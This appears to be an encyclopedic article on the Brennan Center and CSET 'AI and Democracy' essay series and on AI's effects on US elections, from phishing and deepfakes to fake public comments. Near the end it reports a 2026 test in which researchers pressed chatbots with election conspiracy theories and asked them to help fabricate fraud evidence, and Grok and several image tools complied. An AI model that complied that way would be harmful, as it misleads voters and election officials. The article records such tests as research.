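# The Brennan Center's "AI and Democracy" essay series (2023–2024)

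## The series, its authors and its purpose

"AI and Democracy" is a series of seven essays about what generative AI could do to elections and government in the United States. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. The Brennan Center for Justice at New York University School of Law and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) convened the series. The Brennan Center published the essays on its website between October 2023 and April 2024. Each author or team examined how the new tools might damage or improve one part of democratic life, such as campaign advertising or the public's comments on proposed regulations, and closed with recommendations or advice.

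NBC News, in *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes*, calls the Brennan Center a nonpartisan law and policy institute. The center backs no party, but it takes sides on legislation and campaigns for federal voting-rights bills. Lawrence Norden, who heads its elections and government program, said in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that the program does much of its work on election security and often partners with election officials. CSET studies how new technologies affect security. Its contributors to the series came from its CyberAI program, which covers AI and cybersecurity, and from its work on assessing AI systems.

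### Why the series began in autumn 2023

The Brennan Center had taken up the subject well before the first essay came out. In his statement of 8 November to the Senate's *AI Insight Forum* (2023), Norden said the Center had been exploring AI's effects on democracy for over a year, so its work began before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. An earlier Center article, which Brewminate reposted as *How AI Puts Elections at Risk and the Needed Safeguards*, said that AI's impact on elections had received little close study given the size of the risk. It dealt with disinformation and promised further analyses of other dangers.

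By autumn 2023, a year before the presidential election, the public was worried too. The Center's introduction to the series, which beSpacific quoted in *AI's Threats to Election Security*, linked the new awareness of AI to "growing public anxiety about the future of democracy". The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy and Stanford's business school had also gathered experts that August. *Preparing for Generative AI in the 2024 Election*, a white paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Canes-Wrone and colleagues, came out of that meeting.

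President Biden's executive order on AI cannot have prompted the series, because he signed it on 30 October 2023, more than three weeks after the first essay appeared. It did give the two centers an occasion to publicize the series. In the Brennan Center's press release *Technology and Elections Experts on AI's Benefits and Dangers to 2024 Elections* (2023), issued on 2 November, John Bansemer, director of the CyberAI program, cited the order and that week's AI summit in the United Kingdom as signs that governments saw the matter as urgent.

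According to the same release, Norden wanted to learn how AI might change the democratic process, so as to "minimize the risks and maximize the benefits", and Bansemer hoped the essays would provide context and policy recommendations that could safeguard elections. The essays' readers were therefore people who could act on them: legislators, regulators, election officials and, in the case of the advertising essay, campaigns.

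Norden's Senate statement shows how closely the series was tied to lobbying. It lists requested actions in five areas: election information, election administration, election security, voter suppression and public participation. The Center had settled on some of the voter suppression requests more than five months before it published its full argument for them in the essay on that subject. These included a law against knowingly spreading false voting information and limits on the evidence that private citizens may use to challenge a voter's registration.

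### The seven essays

According to a notice on the Election Law Blog, the two centers planned to release the series over the rest of 2023, but publication continued for some months into 2024.

1. On 5 October 2023 Norden and Gowri Ramachandran opened the series with *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security*. They argued that AI makes familiar attacks on election offices cheaper and more convincing, and that the main defense is to adopt the precautions experts have long recommended.
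2. Douglas Kriner, Mekela Panditharatne and Daniel Weiner followed on 2 November with *Artificial Intelligence, Participatory Democracy and Responsive Government*. Their concern was that machine-written letters and comments from invented citizens could mislead officials about what the public wants.
3. In *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, dated 28 November, Christina LaChapelle and Catherine Tucker held that AI offers campaigns cheap, tailored messages at the risk of bland text and invented promises, and that competition for attention may correct some of this.
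4. Weiner and Norden's *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena* appeared in early December; the election-law scholar Rick Hasen noted it on his blog on the 6th. They proposed labels for deceptive media in campaign advertising, and bans on a narrower set of fakes, including those that mislead people about how to vote.
5. Edgardo Cortés, Norden, Heather Frase and Mia Hoffmann wrote *Safeguards for Using Artificial Intelligence in Election Administration*, published on 12 December. They weighed the benefits and risks of AI in the running of elections and, as the title indicates, wanted safeguards around its use.
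6. Josh Goldstein and Andrew Lohn's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* came out on 23 January 2024. The liar's dividend is what a public figure gains by falsely calling a real recording fake, in a public that knows fakes exist. CSET summarizes their remedies as norms against such lies, technology that verifies where a recording came from, and a more discerning public.
7. Panditharatne, whom Aspen Digital lists as the author, closed the series on 16 April 2024 with *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression*. She warned that AI could spread false voting information more widely and help activists to challenge voters' registrations in bulk, and she called for new legal limits on both.

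Good, though indirect, evidence suggests that Weiner and Norden's deepfake essay belongs to the series. Norden and Ramachandran had announced that a later piece would cover manipulated media in political advertising. LaChapelle and Tucker did not cover that subject and wrote that other essays in the series dealt with deepfakes in campaigns and with policy responses to them. Weiner and Norden's essay fits both descriptions.

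Twelve people wrote the seven essays. Five belonged to the Brennan Center (Norden, Ramachandran, Panditharatne, Weiner and Cortés) and four to CSET (Frase, Hoffmann, Goldstein and Lohn). The other three were LaChapelle, the political scientist Kriner, and Tucker, a professor of marketing at MIT. Cortés, a former head of elections in Virginia, advised the Brennan Center on election security.

Brennan Center staff did more of the writing than CSET's researchers, although the series is billed as joint work. They wrote three of the seven essays alone and co-wrote two more, and Norden wrote or co-wrote three. CSET's researchers wrote the liar's dividend essay and made up half the team for the one on election administration. Goldstein and Lohn also reviewed the election security essay before publication. The advertising essay is the only one with no author from either center. It also relies most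 on market forces and recommends the least action by lawmakers.

### What kind of text the essays are

The Brennan Center labels these pieces "expert briefs", and they are best read as policy briefs. Their authors collect what is known, reason about what could follow, and make recommendations, but they produce little new data.

The essays use different kinds of evidence. Norden and Ramachandran relied on conversations with election officials and security specialists, along with public reports and the Center's own earlier surveys. The interviews document what officials feared in 2023, but they are weak evidence of how often those things would happen. One interviewee, Jeremy Epstein of the National Science Foundation, expected AI to help attackers and defenders alike and called the net outcome "wildly uncertain". Another, David Triplett, the elections manager of Ramsey County, Minnesota, wondered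 whether talk about AI's power was adding to public confusion about whether elections can be trusted, a concern that could also apply to this series.

Kriner, Panditharatne and Weiner drew on published experiments and administrative law. Weiner and Norden's essay is mostly a legal analysis of which restrictions on political fakes could survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. LaChapelle and Tucker came closest to producing new evidence. They asked ChatGPT to write a social media advertisement for a fictional candidate, examined the flaws in the result, and found similar flaws when they gave the same prompts to other tools. They did not count how often the flaws occurred, so the test is only an illustration.

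Panditharatne's essay combines documented cases of voter suppression with much forecasting, and she says that the size of AI's role in 2024 was still unknown. Her essay is also the most plainly partisan in the cause of voting rights, and she uses words like "malefactors" and "malcontents". She ends by urging Congress to pass the Freedom to Vote Act, a broad federal bill that she acknowledges does not directly address AI.

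That last recommendation is typical of the Center's authors, who treat AI mainly as something that makes old problems worse. Ron Rivest, an MIT computer scientist who also reviewed the election security essay, told Norden and Ramachandran that generative AI is "really an amplifier". A Brennan Center column on YubaNet pointed out that officials often need to take steps that would make sense even without AI. Many of the recommendations therefore depend less on accurate forecasts: an election office gains from better password security whether or not AI-written scam emails ever arrive in large numbers. But AI also served partly as a new argument for measures the Center already wanted, and the case for those measures depends less on AI than the series title implies. The Center has since continued in this line with *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), which Panditharatne,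 Norden and Weiner helped write.

### What generative AI could do in late 2023

The essays describe the AI tools of their time, and several of their judgments depend on those tools' abilities and limits. The best known were chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. LaChapelle and Tucker noted that such tools were free or cheap, needed almost no training to use, and could write campaign copy for one group of voters after another, hundreds or thousands of times a day.

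Images and sound had also become cheap to produce. A deepfake is realistic video, audio or imagery, made or altered with AI, that shows someone saying or doing something they did not. Weiner and Norden reported that a professor had made a deepfake of himself in eight minutes for $11. Norden and Ramachandran wrote that a clip of under 30 seconds was enough to clone a voice convincingly. Campaigns had already begun to experiment with AI. In June 2023, Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the public health official whom many Republican voters had come to dislike during the Covid-19 pandemic.

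Weiner and Norden treat deepfakes as one kind of manipulated media, which also includes pictures and recordings that people alter with ordinary editing software. A statute that covers only AI-made content would miss a video that went viral in 2020 and made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seem drunk, because its makers used no AI.

The tools also made obvious mistakes. LLMs "hallucinate", meaning they produce false statements as fluently as true ones. In LaChapelle and Tucker's trials, ChatGPT put nonexistent web addresses in the advertisements it wrote. A candidate for mayor of Toronto published a platform document containing an AI-generated picture of a person with three arms. The authors expected such flaws to diminish, and several of their warnings are about the models they thought would come next.

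Some of the series concerns older kinds of software that sort, match and flag records, though the centers presented it as being about generative AI. Election offices had used such software for years. In his Senate statement, Norden listed filtering spam, managing data lists and making a first check of the signatures on mail ballots. *Algorithmic Elections*, a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, adds purging voter records and drawing district lines, and objects that AI experts and policymakers had paid these uses little attention. The risk is that a wrong or biased match can deprive an eligible voter of a ballot, even if no one set out to deceive.

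### Who runs American elections

The United States has no national office that conducts elections. States write most of the rules, within limits set by the Constitution and Congress. Counties, cities and towns do most of the work of keeping registration lists, running polling places, sending out mail ballots and counting votes. Private vendors supply much of the equipment and software.

Federal agencies each have a narrow role in elections. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has helped election offices with security. The Election Assistance Commission gives them guidance, and the Federal Election Commission enforces campaign finance law. The Federal Communications Commission regulates robocalls, automated phone calls that both campaigns and fraudsters use.

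Many of the nearly 10,000 local election officials have very little help. Norden and Ramachandran reported that nearly half of all election offices have at most one full-time employee, and that nearly a third have no full-time staff. Such offices often depend on another county or municipal department for their computers. Many have no press officer who could respond to a fake recording of the local election chief on the evening before a vote.

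One strength of this arrangement is that an attacker who breaks into one county's system has not broken into the next one's. But it also makes almost every remedy in the series slow to carry out. Unless Congress acts, changing the law requires action by up to fifty state legislatures, and changing practice requires thousands of small offices to find the time and money.

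## Election offices, voter rolls and voter suppression

In their security essay for the Brennan Center, Norden and Ramachandran mostly describe attacks that election officials have faced for years. In phishing, for example, a sender poses as a trusted person or company to obtain a password or get someone to open a harmful file. A few days before the 2016 election, Russian military intelligence sent phishing emails to 122 local election officials from addresses that seemed to belong to a supplier of election systems. The FBI later confirmed that the hackers had breached two county election departments. In one, Washington County, Florida, they reached voter files, though there is no evidence that they altered any.

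An attacker with a large language model needs fewer people to write phishing emails, and the emails no longer have the spelling mistakes that used to give them away. Attackers can also use a cloned voice to ask for a password over the phone, or copy an election office's website to give voters the wrong polling place. It was less clear how much AI had already increased such attacks by 2023. Norden and Ramachandran cited Zscaler, a network security company, which reported a 47 percent rise in phishing in 2022 and named AI as a major cause. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, and Zscaler sells protection against phishing. AI also helps defenders by improving the filters that detect malicious emails and software.

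Norden and Ramachandran wanted more election offices to require proof of identity besides a password. They also wanted paper ballots, and audits that compare a sample of those ballots with the machines' totals. The Center estimated that 93 percent of voters used paper ballots in 2022. Eight states still required no post-election audit. Of the 42 that did, 33 had people check the sample by hand, and only five required the strictest kind, a risk-limiting audit, which uses statistics to decide how many ballots people must check to confirm the outcome. Only one in four election office websites used a .gov address, which only verified government bodies can get. In an April 2023 survey by the Center, 29 percent of local officials knew that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would scan their systems for weaknesses.

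Paper records let officials recover the true count after almost any intrusion, but they don't help a voter who stays home because a fake official told her that the polls had closed. For that problem, the series proposed newer and less tested ideas, such as a government-run social media server for verified election accounts, based on a German model, and digital signatures on official records. It acknowledged that the public, and even the officials who would have to use the signatures, might not easily understand them.

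### What happened to the federal help

The plan relied heavily on CISA. Norden and Ramachandran wanted the agency to send advisers to the poorest offices, promote .gov addresses, teach staff to recognize AI-made messages and help offices authenticate their records. CISA had just announced that it would hire ten regional election security advisers.

The second Trump administration then withdrew much of this support. Norden told Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that election officials no longer received the agency's training and free services, and that the federal government had stopped supporting the center through which officials shared information about threats. He doubted that new money would quickly repair the damage. He said many officials would refuse the help because they no longer trust the federal government and the people they used to work with are gone.

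Opinions differ on how well states have made up for the federal cuts. Justin Hendrix, who interviewed Norden, had heard state election administrators at a conference that summer broadly agree that states had filled the gap and were ready for the midterms. But in The Fulcrum's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks*, Derek Tisler of the Brennan Center reported that 75 percent of local officials in the Center's 2026 survey said their state or local government had provided no additional resources to make up for the cuts. Both accounts can be true if states secured their own systems but little of that effort reached the counties.

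R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, had suggested in *AI and the 2024 Election Series Part IV* that state technology agencies and local police could take over some of CISA's work, such as security assessments, given money and time. It wanted Congress to keep the federal role in detecting foreign threats. The survey suggests that most local offices lack the money.

Equipment has lasted better than services. In 2016 a quarter of all votes left no paper record. Nearly every vote now leaves one, and Norden named Louisiana as the only real exception. Tisler relied on this when he discussed Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws even expert researchers would miss. Anthropic at first offered it only to selected firms and operators of critical infrastructure. Tisler called the new danger a difference of degree, and argued that paper records, backups and recovery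 plans would still protect the vote. His argument is persuasive about the count but less reassuring about registration databases and websites, because an office with one employee may not be able to install fixes as fast as attackers can find flaws. Bode and Groome (2026) reported in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that researchers who met at Georgetown a few days before the 2026 midterms also concluded that election officials need more resources and closer coordination with AI companies and civil society.

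### AI inside the election office

Cortés, Norden, Frase and Hoffmann's essay discusses how election offices use AI. Five weeks earlier, Norden had argued for safeguards before the Senate. He expected understaffed offices to adopt AI as quickly as other government agencies had, and he feared that a visible failure would do lasting damage to public trust in elections.

Some offices first use software to compare the signature on a mail ballot's envelope with one on file, and staff can then look at the doubtful cases. But signatures change with age, illness or haste. A voter whose genuine signature fails the check may lose her vote if nobody reaches her in time to correct the mistake.

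In voter roll maintenance, software compares the registration list with other records to find people who may have died or moved. Common names, typing errors and outdated addresses all produce false matches, which affect some groups more than others. Brookings' *8 best practices for state election officials on AI* cites a Wisconsin study that found the process wrongly flagged Black voters as ineligible more than twice as often as white voters, and Hispanic voters almost twice as often. Brookings calls this AI list maintenance, but the Wisconsin system matched government records without generative AI, so better chatbots will not remove the bias.

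An invented example shows why even accurate software can flag many eligible voters. Suppose a state has 5 million registered voters, of whom 1 percent, or 50,000, are no longer eligible. The software correctly flags 90 percent of these, or 45,000 people. It also classifies 99 percent of the 4,950,000 eligible voters correctly, but wrongly flags the other 1 percent, or 49,500 people. Officials therefore receive a list of 94,500 names, slightly more than half of which belong to eligible voters.

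The result depends on how rare the ineligible voters are. If the same software looked for a group of only 500 among the 5 million, it would find 450 of them and flag nearly 50,000 other people, so about 99 percent of the flags would be wrong. Cutting the rate of false flags to 0.1 percent would reduce the number of eligible voters on the first list to 4,950, or about one name in ten.

Human review is the usual safeguard, but at ten minutes a name, the 94,500 cases would take 15,750 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than seven people. Reviewers in a hurry may also accept the software's suggestions without checking them.

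Norden therefore wanted other safeguards in addition to a final human review. He called for federal standards for AI in elections, certification to show officials which products met them, audits and monitoring of systems in use, and federal funding. In 2025 Panditharatne and colleagues added recommendations for bias tests, monitoring of error rates and a system for officials to report harms. President Trump set back the federal part of this program on 20 January 2025 when he repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, which Norden had called an essential first step toward standards.

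A third use is chatbots that answer voters' questions, which could give fluent but false answers in the election office's name. Arizona has been cautious with its BallotBot. According to StateScoop, voters choose from a menu of topics instead of typing questions, and anyone with a different question gets a phone number and an email address. This removes most of what makes a chatbot useful, but it also leaves little room for invented answers.

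### The New Hampshire robocall

Panditharatne's essay for the Brennan Center is about deliberate voter suppression, rather than the accidental harm election offices can cause. It opens with a case from three months earlier. Just before New Hampshire's January 2024 presidential primary, voters received automated calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice. Biden was not on the ballot, and his supporters were asking people to write in his name. The voice told voters to "save your vote" for the general election, as if voting in the primary would use it up. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. Panditharatne called it the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter American voters.

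The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded within weeks by ruling that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the existing robocall law, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. Panditharatne pointed out that people can easily give consent without realizing it, and that political robocalls to landlines, which Americans over 65 use disproportionately, are still allowed without consent. She wanted lawmakers to close the landline exception and to require callers to say clearly, before asking for consent, that they will use AI. The FCC began work on stronger consent rules in August 2024 but had not finished by February 2025, when Panditharatne and colleagues urged it to finish and repeated the request about landlines.

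Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had commissioned the calls, said that he wanted to warn the public about AI. In September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, which would have been just as illegal if a human had impersonated Biden. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every charge in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. That defense depended heavily on the unusual status of one primary, so the acquittal is a poor guide to how a similar case would end elsewhere.

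### EagleAI and mass voter challenges

Panditharatne's other main example is the voter challenge, a formal claim that a registered voter is ineligible. Private citizens may file these challenges in most states. Before the 2022 election, a handful of activists in Georgia challenged close to 100,000 registrations. In one county, a single organization challenged more than 6 percent of all registered voters, and officials had to check tens of thousands of names. Some of the voters, including homeless people, had to defend their registrations at short notice.

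EagleAI is a program that speeds up challenges to voter registrations. It compares voter lists with other records, including obituaries, business addresses and prison data, and lets the user prepare a challenge form in a few clicks. According to one demonstration, it can also store the forms so that activists can file them on the last permitted day, when officials have the least time to examine them. Its makers say that it uses AI and several layers of algorithms and can identify matches of the "highest tier confidence". At least one Georgia county approved it for official use in maintaining its voter rolls. Panditharatne objected that activists could then use the program to prepare challenges while officials used it to help judge them.

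Every voter list contains people who have died or moved away, and federal law requires states to make a reasonable effort to remove them. Small offices fall behind, so users of EagleAI can argue that they do work the county has no staff for. They can add that a flag removes nobody, because officials still decide each case. The invented example above shows why that answer is weak. If half the flags are wrong, the volunteers have given the county a lot of checking to do, and eligible voters may have to prove their eligibility.

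How much AI contributes is less clear. The activists of 2022 made their 100,000 challenges by simple matching against change-of-address and property records. Panditharatne described EagleAI only as "seemingly" driven by AI algorithms. She documented that Georgia's rules permitted mass challenges and that software was making them easier to file, which would be a reason for reform even if EagleAI used no AI.

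Her main remedy, which would apply either way, is for states to accept a private challenge only from someone with firsthand knowledge that the voter may be ineligible. Matches from a database would not count. This would also exclude good evidence. A stranger who found a death record could not use it, even though it is far more reliable than a neighbor's impression. A rule that admits certain official records and rejects scraped or commercial data would keep more of the good evidence.

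Georgia's legislators took an approach closer to this in a law that Governor Brian Kemp signed in May 2024, three weeks after the essay came out. The law lists facts that can justify a challenge, such as a voter's death or a tax exemption for a home in another jurisdiction, and lets challengers use government records to show them. A match with the postal service's change-of-address list is not enough on its own. County boards must postpone challenges that arrive in the last 45 days before an election, which removes much of the advantage of filing late. Voting-rights groups opposed the law because it made mass challenges easier. Georgia's counties rejected most of the challenges they received before the 2024 election. In their review of that year, Panditharatne and colleagues reported that activists had used AI systems to support voter suppression, but concluded that the worst predictions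 about AI had not come true.

### What a deceiver has to know

Laws against deceiving voters usually require that the speaker knew the claim was false. Panditharatne argued that someone who builds a chatbot to mislead people about voting might escape liability because they don't know in advance each false sentence it will produce. She proposed holding developers liable if they know the tool is designed to produce false claims and it then spreads falsehoods about when, where or how to vote.

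R Street raises the obvious objection that regulating AI-generated election information could violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the Constitution protects many lies, but in 2018 it wrote that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Panditharatne's proposal covers only that subject, so it is easier to defend legally than most limits on political fakes. Liability for making a tool is less certain, because prosecutors would have to prove what the tool was designed to do. A developer could say that he built it for satire or research, or that someone else altered it after its release.

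In the best-known recent case, Douglass Mackey, an online influencer, posted fake Clinton campaign advertisements in 2016 that told Black voters they could vote from home. Panditharatne cited his 2023 conviction as an example of the law working. A federal appeals court overturned it in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he had joined a conspiracy. Whether he knew the messages were false did not decide this case either, and a direct ban on such messages would have helped prosecutors more than a lower standard of knowledge. The Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act would impose such a ban in the 60 days before a federal election, but Congress has passed neither that bill nor the Freedom to Vote Act, which contains it. Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia already had comparable laws when Panditharatne wrote.

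### Asking a chatbot how to vote

The proposed standard would not apply to the maker of an ordinary chatbot that gets a deadline wrong by mistake. In the first essay, Norden and Ramachandran had warned about such errors, writing that AI was not equipped to answer questions about how and where to vote or to judge the latest election conspiracy theory. They wanted chatbots to state their limits and send people to official sources. Early tests supported their warning. In 2024, expert testers rated about half of the answers from several AI models inaccurate, including one that Californians could vote by text message, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*

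The question matters more now, because about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). The Brennan Center returned to it in August 2026 with the brief *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, which Norden wrote with six others. They posed as people drawn to conspiracy theories, asked the major chatbots about rigged machines, fraudulent mail ballots and similar claims, and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory, though Norden had expected them to give in, since they tend to flatter their users. On this point the 2023 warning no longer holds, at least for well-known claims. A new rumor on election night would be a harder test, though Norden expects most new rumors to repeat old themes.

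The details were much less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three contained a factual error. Many of the broken links led to government pages, including CISA's, that the Trump administration had taken down. The chatbots were also poor at recognizing AI-made images, sometimes including their own.

The researchers then tested whether AI tools would help fabricate evidence of election fraud. Most chatbots refused to write instructions for fake images in bulk, but Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, complied, and every image tool they tried produced at least some deceptive pictures. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the Center repeated the image tests on six generators in October, only one company had made real improvements.

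The brief did not test practical questions about voting, but another study did. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), an NPR story, reports the results. The Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, put voters' questions to seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been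 inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the ordinary website.

These numbers do not measure how much chatbots have improved since 2024, because the two tests used different questions and scoring methods. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the midterms, did find that accuracy was rising, although answers were often incomplete and inconsistent. In the October test, accuracy varied widely between products and depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so the worst performers could probably do much better with methods their competitors already use. Until they do, voters should check registration deadlines with their election office.

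## Public comments, letters to lawmakers and government decisions

In their essay for the Brennan Center, Kriner, Panditharatne and Weiner discuss the risk that AI could mislead the government about its citizens' views. They start from the political theorist Robert Dahl's view that a democracy continually responds to what its citizens prefer. Officials can respond only if they can tell what people want. Polls help, but they capture little detail, so officials also rely on letters and written comments. Generative AI can produce any number of these, all worded differently, under the names of people who don't exist. Officials may then mistake the fakes for public opinion or overlook the real messages among them.

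In federal rulemaking, a procedure called notice and comment requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's written comments. Interest groups have long tried to distort this input through astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Repeated wording used to expose these campaigns, but the essay warns that AI removes that clue. Its main example is a 2017 case from which Farrell and Schneier had already drawn the same lesson in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* in May 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

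### The net neutrality comments

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. When the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. According to the essay, bots sent over a million of them in the names of fake constituents who favored repeal. But Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General* that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, had found nearly 18 million fake comments.

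The essay's figure probably comes from the data scientist Jeff Kao, whose 2017 HackerNoon article, *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked*, identified 1.3 million comments from a single campaign, whereas James counted fakes from every source. Broadband for America, an industry group, paid for more than 8.5 million comments in favor of repeal. A 19-year-old Californian submitted 7.7 million in defense of net neutrality, and an unknown source sent another 1.6 million on the same side. Slightly more than half of the fakes therefore opposed repeal, but the essay mentions only those that supported it.

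Most of the industry's fake comments needed only a list of names, though the essay presents the case as an example of what people can do with AI tools. Broadband for America's $4.2 million campaign relied on firms that collect consumers' details. According to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, websites offered people rewards, such as discounted children's movies, for their personal information. The firms were supposed to get each person's consent to a comment but made it up instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* recounts that one company copied about 1.4 million names from stolen data dumped online. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. Three of the firms agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million.

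Much of the repetition was easy to see. Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017), in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, found that only 6 percent of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38 percent of the total. Kao's 1.3 million were harder to spot because a program had built almost every one from a different combination of synonyms. He found the template by converting each comment into numbers representing its meaning and grouping comments with similar numbers. The essay is most convincing on the point that a large language model can vary the argument and tone as well as the words, which would make this method much less effective.

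Repetition is evidence of an organized campaign, though, and many of those are honest. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) points out that even a fill-in-the-blanks comment can be genuine if a real person chose the words and signed it. The best way to check whether a comment is genuine is to ask the person named on it. Startup Policy Lab did so by email, according to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017). Of the respondents whose addresses appeared on comments for repealing net neutrality, 88 percent said they had not sent them, compared with 4 percent for comments against repeal. This check works however well a machine writes, but only if the named person exists. That may be why it missed the millions of fake comments that supported net neutrality.

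Kao also read a random sample of 1,000 from the nearly 800,000 comments that belonged to no campaign, and found only three that clearly favored repeal. The FCC still repealed the rules in a party-line vote in December 2017, despite public signs of widespread fraud. Walker (2021) concluded in *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality* that people in power may ignore fraud that helps their side. The industry discussed in its own documents giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", and the comments probably did more to excuse the decision than to cause it.

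### How much the number of comments matters

*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), written by former federal officials who had to read and answer comments, notes that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of the arguments matters instead. The Brennan Center essay complains that regulators discount most comments about values in favor of a few technical ones, often from industry. This weakens its warning about federal rules, because a million fake comments that merely support a proposal would give the agency almost nothing new to answer. Plausible but false technical evidence would be a more serious threat.

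Journalists do cite comment totals, and until September 2026 anyone could inflate the total on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, without any AI. The site's form had a question about how many people an attached file represented, and the answer, up to 999,999, was added to the site's count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe raising one total from 310 to over a million by the next day in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September.

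### The email experiment

For letters to lawmakers, the essay relies on a 2020 field experiment by Kriner and Sarah Kreps, both of Cornell University, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and the researchers used these letters to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates.

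Legislators answered both kinds of email about equally often on gun control and health care. On education, they answered GPT-3's emails slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, GPT-3's emails got about 4 percent fewer replies. The essay gives slightly different figures of 35,000 emails and a 2 percent gap on those three issues. The Brookings account gives 2 percent as the gap across all six issues, which is about the average of three gaps near zero and three of 4 percent.

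Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy legislator would not answer an obviously robotic message. The similar reply rates suggest that GPT-3's letters rarely deterred offices from replying, but they don't show that anyone believed a letter, counted it as a constituent's opinion or changed a vote. An office that sends everyone a standard reply would answer human-written and GPT-3 letters equally often, even if its staff had doubts. A lower reply rate does not prove that staff detected a machine, since they may have found the letter dull. Each legislator received only about five emails, so the experiment did not test how offices would handle a large volume of them.

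Some legislators noticed mistakes, such as "Rebecca Johnson" describing herself as a single father in one letter. Newer models make far fewer errors of this kind, so offices have fewer clues than they had in 2020.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air regulator for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules that favored electric heaters over gas ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. A public affairs consultant had hired the company.

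The evidence of fraud is worrying but thin. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five answers. Two people confirmed sending the emails, and three knew nothing about them. Five answers are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of them, because CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in this campaign. Insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge.

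Ten people denied sending emails opposing air-quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area, as part of a campaign that used a platform called Speak4. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named in them had not sent them. California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

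In all three places, the people who came forward were real people whose names someone had used. This is closer to the 2017 fraud than to the invented citizens in the essay. Local boards also look more vulnerable than federal agencies, because they normally hear from so few people that a few thousand emails can seem like a public outcry.

### Floods of records requests

Open records laws let the public demand government documents. Before the 2022 midterms, national groups that spread conspiracy theories mobilized citizens to send local election offices large numbers of requests. Some requests were for security procedures or the serial numbers of voting machines, and officials did not always know what they could legally withhold. The essay warns that bots could send many more such requests just before an election. State laws typically don't limit automated requests or let officials refuse them.

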